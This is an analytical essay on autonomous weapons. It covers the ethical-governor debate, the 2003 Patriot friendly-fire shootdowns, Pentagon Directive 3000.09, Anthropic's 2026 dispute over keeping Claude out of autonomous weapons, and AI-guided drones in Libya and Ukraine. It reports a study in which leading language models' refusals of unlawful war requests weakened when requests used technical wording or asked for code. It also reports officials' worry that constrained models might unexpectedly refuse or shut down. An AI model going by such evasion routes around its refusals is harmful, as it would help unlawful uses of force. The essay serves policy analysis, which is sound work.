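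Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon intended to use Arkin's system. Later researchers have put more effort into measuring how well machines handle such rules. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which was under way in 2025, pays contractors to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. These benchmarks could supply some of the error rates missing from Arkin's argument, although a score from a simulated town would not show how a system handles a real enemy's tricks.

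Large language models offer another way to express the law, because they take instructions in ordinary words. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight leading models would refuse requests that openly violated the laws of war. Most refused, and a standard safety instruction improved their explanations. But requests in technical language or for computer code exposed weaknesses.

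Unlike Arkin's logic, a language model might cope with a situation that no one wrote a constraint for. But engineers cannot list every sentence it may receive, so they cannot test it exhaustively, as they could a system with 20 true-or-false statements. The requests in the test were also explicitly unlawful. A drone's camera does not label a building as a hospital that is treating patients, and the model would need that information before it could refuse.

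### Better than which soldier?

Arkin answered his critics in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), which appeared in the issue after Sharkey and Suchman's article. He argued that robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. He wanted to confine them to narrow missions, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper, and have them work alongside soldiers. He preferred a moratorium to a ban while researchers found out whether such robots were possible, and later titled an article *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, So Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature* (2015).

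Human Rights Watch argued that removing human emotion also removes compassion, which can stop a soldier from firing at civilians. Anderson and colleagues replied that much of the law of armed conflict exists to restrain soldiers' emotions, especially fear and anger. Both are right about some soldiers, but the 2006 survey does not show which effect is larger, because it covered misconduct and did not count how often someone had a legal target and chose not to shoot.

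Anderson and colleagues add that automation may help civilians by shortening the delay between identifying a target and hitting it, which leaves less time for a family to walk into the area. This benefit depends on correct identification. If the target is the wrong car, a shorter delay also leaves less time for someone to notice the mistake.

In Arkin's own opinion survey, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The respondents were mostly young Western men with a positive attitude towards technology, so the survey does not represent the public, but one might have expected this group to be more favourable to such robots.

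Sixty-nine per cent also thought that robots would make it easier to start wars. This is only the respondents' opinion, and Anderson and colleagues point out that artillery and missiles raise similar worries. But if robots did lead to more wars, they could do better than soldiers in every firefight and still leave civilians worse off. If they cut the civilian deaths in each war by 30 per cent, a 43 per cent rise in the number of equally deadly wars would cancel the gain.

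The comparison between a soldier and a robot also leaves out a third option, a soldier who has a governor. Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component that forces a second opinion, which can check a human's decision too. Suppose soldiers wrongly approve three attacks in every 100 and a governor would block two of them. Together they would make one mistake in 100, and a robot on its own would have to do better than that to justify removing the soldier. This doesn't apply to missions where no person can stay in contact or react in time.

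Arkin's claim is more plausible for narrow missions, but the governor also has less to do in them. If officers have evacuated the civilians and know that only one sniper is left in the building, a robot needs little understanding of the law to avoid harming anyone else. In a crowded market it would need a great deal, including the ability to identify people, which the prototype assumed.

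## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Early on 23 March 2003, days after the invasion of Iraq began, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Soldiers were at the controls both times, so the accidents are a good test of the idea that a person on the scene will catch a machine's mistake.

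Nine years later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires some limits to be built into the weapon and leaves many more to officials.

### Why the crew fired on the Tornado

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what it found:

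1. The battery's computer held criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars such as Patriot's own. The criteria covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly reply to an electronic challenge.
2. The Tornado began its descent towards its base, and its flight profile met the criteria.
3. A symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
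4. The battery challenged the aircraft through "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system in which equipment on the aircraft answers a coded signal. No answer came.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a friendly aircraft could match them just by coming in to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

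The crew could have overruled the computer, but they had little independent information to do it with. The symbol came from the computer, which had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they took the missing reply as confirmation.

The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

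Other units had a better picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The British inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew also believed a missile was heading towards them, so waiting seemed dangerous.

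Planners had missed a chance to prevent the encounter before the Tornado took off. The crew followed the published procedures for returning to base, but the planners had written them without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The built-in rule, the human check and the limit on use therefore all failed on the same night.

Less is known about the F/A-18 shootdown. The Register (2004) reported that White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists his death as a misclassification followed by approval to fire, but this one-line summary is weak evidence of what the crew did.

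In January 2005 a Defense Science Board task force reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It said the system operated largely automatically and crews were trained to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. If every sortie carried the same risk, a trial with 1,000 flights would have had a 95 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong.

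### What the directive demands of a weapon

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The reissue was the first major update, according to the introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive.

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines "failure" in terms that cover much of what went wrong with Patriot in Kuwait, though it does not mention that system. The definition includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and unanticipated situations.

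The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It therefore measures a weapon mainly against their intentions. It makes four main demands on design:

- **Predictability.** The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
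- **Time and area.** It must complete an attack within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing.
- **Security.** It must have suitable protection against tampering and cyberattack.
- **Controls.** It must show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

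The rule on time and area is a built-in constraint that earlier weapons had in cruder forms. A weapon without a working radio link cannot get operator input, so it has to stop. Harpy would meet the rule's time requirement because it self-destructs at the end of its search.

A limit on area is harder to enforce because it depends on the weapon locating itself accurately. If an enemy jams a loitering munition's satellite navigation and its backup drifts by a kilometre every ten minutes, then after 40 minutes the munition may be attacking targets four kilometres outside its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside. The directive's requirement to test against countermeasures should expose this weakness if the tests include jamming.

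The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If they lost communications, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. An armed drone could finish an attack on the tank its operator had selected, but it could not look for another.

The 2023 version has no such rule. It reaches part of the same result through its definitions, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and normally needs senior approval. The change matters, though. Engineers once had to exclude this behaviour from a semi-autonomous drone, and now officials may approve it. (Drones in current wars often lose their links, so the case is far from rare.)

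### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is its best-known phrase, but the glossary does not define it. American diplomats in Geneva have defended the flexibility because the right amount of judgment may differ between a ship's gun and a drone over a city.

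The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who studies an area, finds no civilians and sends in a weapon for ten minutes has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if the weapon then picks the target. The ICRC also expects people to make their assessment before activating the weapon, but it derives strict limits from that duty, whereas the directive lets officials decide how much judgement is appropriate.

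The phrase alone does not settle whether the Patriot crew exercised an appropriate level of judgement. They had about a minute to decide, and their display had already labelled the Tornado a missile. One official might consider that appropriate because a real missile would have left no more time. Another might say that the crew lacked the information to judge. The directive's requirements for readable displays and training would support the second official, but it sets no minimum time and does not require operators to have a source of information separate from the weapon's own classifier.

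### Tests, and changes after the tests

The directive requires engineers to check hardware and software and to test the whole weapon in realistic conditions. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. After the initial operational tests, the Pentagon's testing office can direct further data collection. Engineers must also test that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

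Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. DARPA's story of the air-defence radar, which took days to correct, shows why speed matters. But faster fixes leave less time for testing. If an enemy finds a trick on Monday and engineers fix it by Tuesday, the engineers have only one night to check the fix for new faults.

The directive sets no maximum error rate for weapons, unlike the 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent limits for anti-personnel mines. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. That is sensible, since any weapon that fires carries some risk of an unintended attack. The directive assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

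The directive's standard has no numerical threshold, so it is hard to fail. If tests showed that a drone attacks one civilian vehicle in every 500 it encounters, nobody could tell from the directive whether the drone passes. The reviewers would have to decide, and other reviewers could decide differently about the same drone.

### Who has to approve it?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Among other things, the officials verify that the weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, that the design accounts for risks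 to things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Approval to attack radars in a desert would therefore not automatically cover attacks on lorries in a town.

Officials may skip the senior review for four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
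- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and attack only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels, and likewise attack only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A Patriot battery would probably fall under one of these exemptions. It can count as semi-autonomous if the crew approves each launch, or as a defense against sudden attacks if it fires automatically under supervision. The directive's most prominent safeguard would therefore probably not apply to the kind of system whose failures killed three airmen. The duties on design and testing would still apply, and they matter more for Patriot than that safeguard does, because the fault lay in the criteria and the training.

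The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how crews use them. The directive defines such a weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so naming a model of tank is not enough. A missile that locks on after launch still qualifies if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that its seeker will find only the selected targets.

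At the earlier density of one neutral ship per 200 square nautical miles, a missile with a fresh report of the target's position might scan ten square nautical miles and meet 0.05 neutral ships on average. The same missile with a stale report might scan 160 and meet 0.8. The first attack looks semi-autonomous and the second much less so, although the hardware is the same. The directive gives no figure for the boundary between the two. It forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without approval, so the boundary limits how they may use the missile.

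In cases of "urgent military need", the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver lifts only the review requirements, so the duties to design the weapon with limits, test it and obey the law of war still apply. But without the review, no senior official has to verify that the engineers carried out those duties. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

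### Duties of the weapon and duties of officials

The directive is an order to people inside the Pentagon, so it reaches software only when they put its demands into a design.

| Subject | What the weapon must be able to do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Stop, or get operator input, if it cannot stay within them | Decide which time and area they intend |
| Interference | Resist tampering and hacking | Watch for changes that call for new tests |
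| Human judgement | Show its status and let operators switch functions on and off | Train operators and certify the training |
| Law of war | Nothing specific | Review the weapon's legality and use it lawfully |
| Senior review | Nothing | Approve the weapon twice, unless it is exempt or has a waiver |

The directive treats the law of war differently from Arkin's ethical governor. It doesn't require a weapon to recognise a hospital or refuse an unlawful order. Commanders and operators must follow the law and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must carry out what they intend. A weapon that stays inside the area a commander chose is working as designed, even if the commander chose an area full of civilians by mistake.

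This division spares the software from making judgements that nobody knows how to code. It also leaves little protection if an officer specifies the wrong area or the situation changes after launch, unless the weapon can still receive an order.

The directive does not cover unguided munitions, weapons in cyberspace or mines, including the Gators that American forces may have scattered in Iran. Foreign sales go through other procedures, and foreign buyers do not have to follow the Pentagon's rules on use.

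### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered officials to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by late October. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the policy, though officials could have changed it without an announcement.

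They had done so with another document in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved without public disclosure. The doctrine foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

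A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's choice. The directive has never included a general requirement for a human in the loop, and it would let the department choose otherwise after a review.

Trump's memorandum also asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A weapon could do this by attacking exactly what a general had authorised, so replacing "appropriate levels of human judgment" with this phrase could remove much of the requirement for human judgment. The memorandum alone doesn't show that the Pentagon intends to replace it.

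In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a limited update to the definitions. Tan has a point about the need for one, because the exemptions depend on whether a weapon is semi-autonomous and whether its operator has selected a specific group of targets. Loosening either definition would let more weapons avoid the review, even if the review itself stayed the same.

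### Does the directive hold anything back?

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed it with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The directive prohibits no class of autonomous weapon, including those that target people.
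2. Its central standard, "appropriate" judgement, is undefined.
3. Officials can approve a weapon that critics would ban, exempt it or waive the review.
4. So the directive gives programmes a route to approval, and can make a controversial weapon look acceptable.

The directive can be defended on the same facts, because the approval process gives officials several chances to refuse a weapon, and a named official who signs can be blamed. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that experts welcomed the 2023 version because it clarified the process, with a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through it. The experts found no major new limits on development, even though the text had grown from 15 pages to 24.

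The dispute would be easier to settle if anyone outside the Pentagon knew which weapons the reviewers had refused. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in 2019 that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. In January 2023 a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged programmes from applying, or programmes may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions or gone through the review in secret. The first possibility would favour the directive's defenders, the second would give each side some support, and the third would favour neither side.

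The autonomous weapon LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service, which suggests that officials can be cautious without a directive. It is less clear whether the current leadership would be cautious without one. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI, and in September he announced a new command focused on autonomous weapons.

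In a survey published on 14 October 2026 and reported by KJZZ, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

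The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, so it can't show how often the Pentagon breaks Directive 3000.09. But it weakens the argument that written duties are enough. The directive requires monitoring for changes that would call for new tests, and that work needs paid staff.

The waiver gets more attention than it deserves in this dispute, because officials who wanted an autonomous weapon could simply approve it. The directive is a reasonable safeguard against careless developers who have not tested their software or told operators how to switch a function off, but a weak one against leaders who have decided to field a risky weapon, since they conduct the reviews and can rewrite the policy.

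### Anthropic's attempt to add a stricter limit

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier which makes the AI model Claude, asked for contract terms that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons, a limit the directive lacks, and out of surveillance of Americans. According to Broadband Breakfast, Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

After months of talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries. The company sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, as The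 Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports.

The bar on autonomous weapons seems to have involved both contract terms and technical controls. Anthropic sought contractual assurances, but the appeals court's majority also relied on Claude's "built-in restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The public accounts do not explain which military requests those restrictions would have blocked.

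A contract term against use in autonomous weapons and a model trained to refuse such work would catch different uses. Suppose a contractor sends a model pictures and asks which vehicles are tanks. The request may look the same whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will use it to attack, so even a model trained to refuse could help without detecting anything wrong. The contract would forbid the drone's use, but Anthropic would have to find out about it, which could be hard inside a secret programme. When the purpose is clear from the request, the model's refusal works even if nobody is enforcing the contract.

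Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. This is a real danger if soldiers depend on the model. The Pentagon's directive also requires a weapon to stop in some circumstances, but the commander sets those limits and can plan around them, which is impossible with a refusal that testing did not reveal.

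Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of supply-chain risk for which the law permits blacklisting. Her argument is stronger for a contract term, which the Pentagon can read before it buys, than for a trained refusal, because even the developer may not be able to predict every case in which the model will refuse. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

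Anthropic said it imposed the bar on weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons. This reason, like the technical objections that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility raised in the 1980s, would not rule out a weapon that passed its tests. The directive's testing requirements are supposed to establish whether a weapon is reliable enough, so the company and the Pentagon disagreed partly about who should judge the results.

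Trump's June memorandum would settle that question in the Pentagon's favour. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A supplier could still tell the Pentagon that its model was unfit for an autonomous weapon, but it would have no technical means of stopping one. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court for a review, while Lin's decision remained in effect.

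## Drones that attack after losing their radio link

Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have a pilot who watches the drone's camera feed and steers it into the target by radio. The enemy can jam this link by drowning the signals in noise. Pilots often lose contact shortly before impact, so a remotely piloted drone may have no more supervision than a homing torpedo for the last part of its flight.

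Drones can also lose their link without being jammed. The Ukrainian Hornet drone communicates through a satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. Some pilots avoid radio by steering through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, but the cable adds weight and can snag. Others rely on software to finish the attack. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters about a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

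### Three things a drone can do when the link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do on its own. It can continue towards the target the pilot chose, look for another target of an approved type in an approved area, or abort.

The first option is well documented. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how "target lock" works:

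1. The pilot finds a target on the screen and marks it.
2. The drone's software follows that object in the camera picture and corrects the course.
3. If jamming cuts the video or the controls, the software carries on to the target.

Some of the evidence comes from Russia, which had no reason to advertise the product. Russian forces intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that the video shows the drone locking on and continuing after it lost the signal. According to Trench Art, a publication on the war, short-range drones began using such software on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

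A person still chooses the target in this case, so the weapon is not autonomous as long as it stays locked on that target. The risk depends on how long the drone flies alone. At 30 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 300 metres from its target takes ten seconds to arrive, and not much can change in that time. From two kilometres it takes more than a minute, and a bus could pull up beside the target. The lock is also less reliable from far away, because the target may fill only a few pixels of the camera image.

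The second option makes the drone an autonomous weapon. There is less evidence that drones have done this, and most of the argument about Libya and Ukraine is over whether they have.

Public accounts of these drones contain little about whether they have a rule to abort. Such a rule would be easy to write and test, and the Pentagon's directive requires something like it when a weapon can't stay within its intended time and area. But if every drone aborted when it lost its signal, a jammer would protect everything around it, so an army fighting for survival has a strong reason to leave the rule out.

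### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces of the UN-backed government had used it a year earlier while pursuing the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the passage. The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

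The panel had not established that a robot had hunted people by itself, although several newspapers concluded that this had happened for the first time. The panel's "or" leaves unclear which weapon made any particular attack. A drone that can attack without a link may still have had one, and a pilot may have chosen its targets. The panel also did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. It mentioned "significant casualties", but in a sentence about Haftar's air-defence systems, and the government's forces were also using howitzers and rocket launchers in that offensive. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, likewise found no definite claim that such weapons had killed anyone.

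Statements by the manufacturer, STM, do not settle the matter, because the company had a commercial interest in them. STM had advertised machine-learning software that could respond to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". After the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

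Witnesses could not have settled the question either. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst Rešlová cites, pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is choosing its targets. Investigators would need the drone's software settings or flight records, and the panel published neither.

Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Kargus drones "autonomously" hunted down the retreating fighters. The panel did not use that word to describe the attacks. Russell also argues that attacking troops in full retreat was unlawful, but retreating soldiers usually remain lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. The more serious legal problem is that a drone without a radio link might not detect a surrender.

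### A "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who had supplied the technology. According to ТСН's summary of his account, *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode" and looked for targets by themselves.

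Nobody could watch the test because the drones had no video link. The unit sent piloted drones afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy said they found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. He was not there and did not name the unit, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about the test.

This is weak evidence that the drones killed those soldiers. Chasiv Yar was one of the most fiercely contested places on the front, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the report as unconfirmed. The claim that the test took place is more believable, since Kokhanovskyy was describing something his own government says it doesn't allow.

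The main limit on the drones seems to have been the area in which they could attack. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to the translation in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If he meant this literally, the software made no exception for a wounded man or a medic. The commander would have had to know that only enemy fighters were in the area and that none of them would surrender in the next few minutes, which nobody can know.

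### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence of an autonomous attack comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian officers and drone experts who examined the wreckage concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that it had chosen its final target itself. The target was probably the propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

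The investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer, but no antenna through which a pilot could have steered the drone. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they could also read the drone's recognition software because it was unencrypted. Nvidia confirmed what the computer was. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing such drones near the city since May, according to 24 часа's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*.

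The missing antenna is strong evidence that no person was steering the drone at the end. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, but it would have little use for recognition software. Most of the investigators were on one side of the war, though, and they inferred from what the software could recognise that the drone had chosen the propane tanks.

Even so, people still made many of the choices behind the strike. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the American think tank CSIS, says the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. If the investigators are right, someone picked a petrol station in a city and someone else trained the software to look for propane tanks. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects. The drone may therefore have worked as its makers intended, and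 more accurate software would have made it more likely to hit the tanks. A coded ban on attacking petrol stations could have saved the three civilians, but only if the Russian forces had been willing to include it.

### How common are such attacks?

Independent researchers have mostly found that people still choose the targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, reached a similar conclusion about both sides in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. That article, based on more than a dozen interviews, appeared before the Zaporizhzhia attack.

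Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that every system then on the battlefield kept people "largely" involved, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He knows Ukrainian drones well but isn't an authority on Russia's, and "largely" allows for exceptions.

Other claims go further and are harder to check:

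- Ukraine's Khartiia brigade says its Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).
- An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, after which it searches for the target by itself.
- A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, calls Russia's MS001 a machine that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", as Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports.

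Soldiers and manufacturers may exaggerate what their own weapons can do, and a general may exaggerate what the enemy's can do. Wreckage from an MS001 can show that the drone had a powerful computer, but not how often MS001s choose targets without human help.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is hard to classify. Ukraine says that drones which lost their signal continued along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. But people had chosen the bases and the type of target. Recognition software was also very unlikely to mistake a civilian object for a bomber, because hardly anything civilian on a military airfield looks like one.

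No other war seems to have produced public evidence as detailed as the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Anews, a Turkish news site, notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

### From a written rule to a score

Engineers and commanders can check a rule on area or time before launch. An engineer can confirm that the software compares the drone's position with the right boundary, and a commander can look at that boundary on a map. The rule can fail if the drone miscalculates its position, but everyone can still agree on what it prohibits.

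In learned recognition, by contrast, engineers train the software on thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts many numbers until it can sort new pictures into categories such as "military truck" or "person". The software gives each object a score, and the drone treats the object as a target if the score is above a chosen threshold. A programmer can write "attack only tanks", but no line in the software defines a tank in terms that a lawyer could check. Investigators might therefore learn from Katola's unencrypted code what the drone was meant to find, but not what else it would have mistaken for that target.

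Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. When he demonstrated it on his own computer, vehicles in the foreground scored up to 90 per cent and distant ones scored less. As with the certainties in Arkin's ethical governor, a high score does not show how often the software is right. The only way to find that out is to test the software on examples.

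A Ukrainian officer was less impressed. He said that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

The test examples may also differ from battlefield conditions. Software trained on few images of snow can make mistakes in it, and Stepanenko says that after Operation Spiderweb the Russians put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft to make them harder to recognise.

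### Why half the alerts may be civilian

Even software with low error rates can raise many false alarms if most of the vehicles it scans are civilian. In an invented example, a drone searches a road with 50 civilian vehicles and one military one. It detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. The expected result is 0.95 correct alerts (1 × 0.95) and 1 false alert (50 × 0.02), so about 51 per cent of the expected alerts are for civilian vehicles.

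The same software does much better or worse on a different road:

| Civilian vehicles for each military one | Expected correct alerts | Expected false alerts | Civilian share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1 | 51 per cent |
| 500 | 0.95 | 10 | 91 per cent |

A drone that explodes can act on only one alert. If it meets the 51 vehicles in random order, attacks the first one it flags, and makes its errors independently, it will hit a civilian vehicle about 38 per cent of the time. It will hit the military vehicle about 60 per cent of the time and flag nothing about 2 per cent of the time.

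Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent to bring the civilian share of alerts on this road down to 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they had done so, they would have to test the system on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm, and the result would hold only for similar vehicles, weather and camera angles. A commander could achieve most of this reduction without changing the software by limiting the drone's use to the emptier road in the first row, if there is one.

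### More precise than what?

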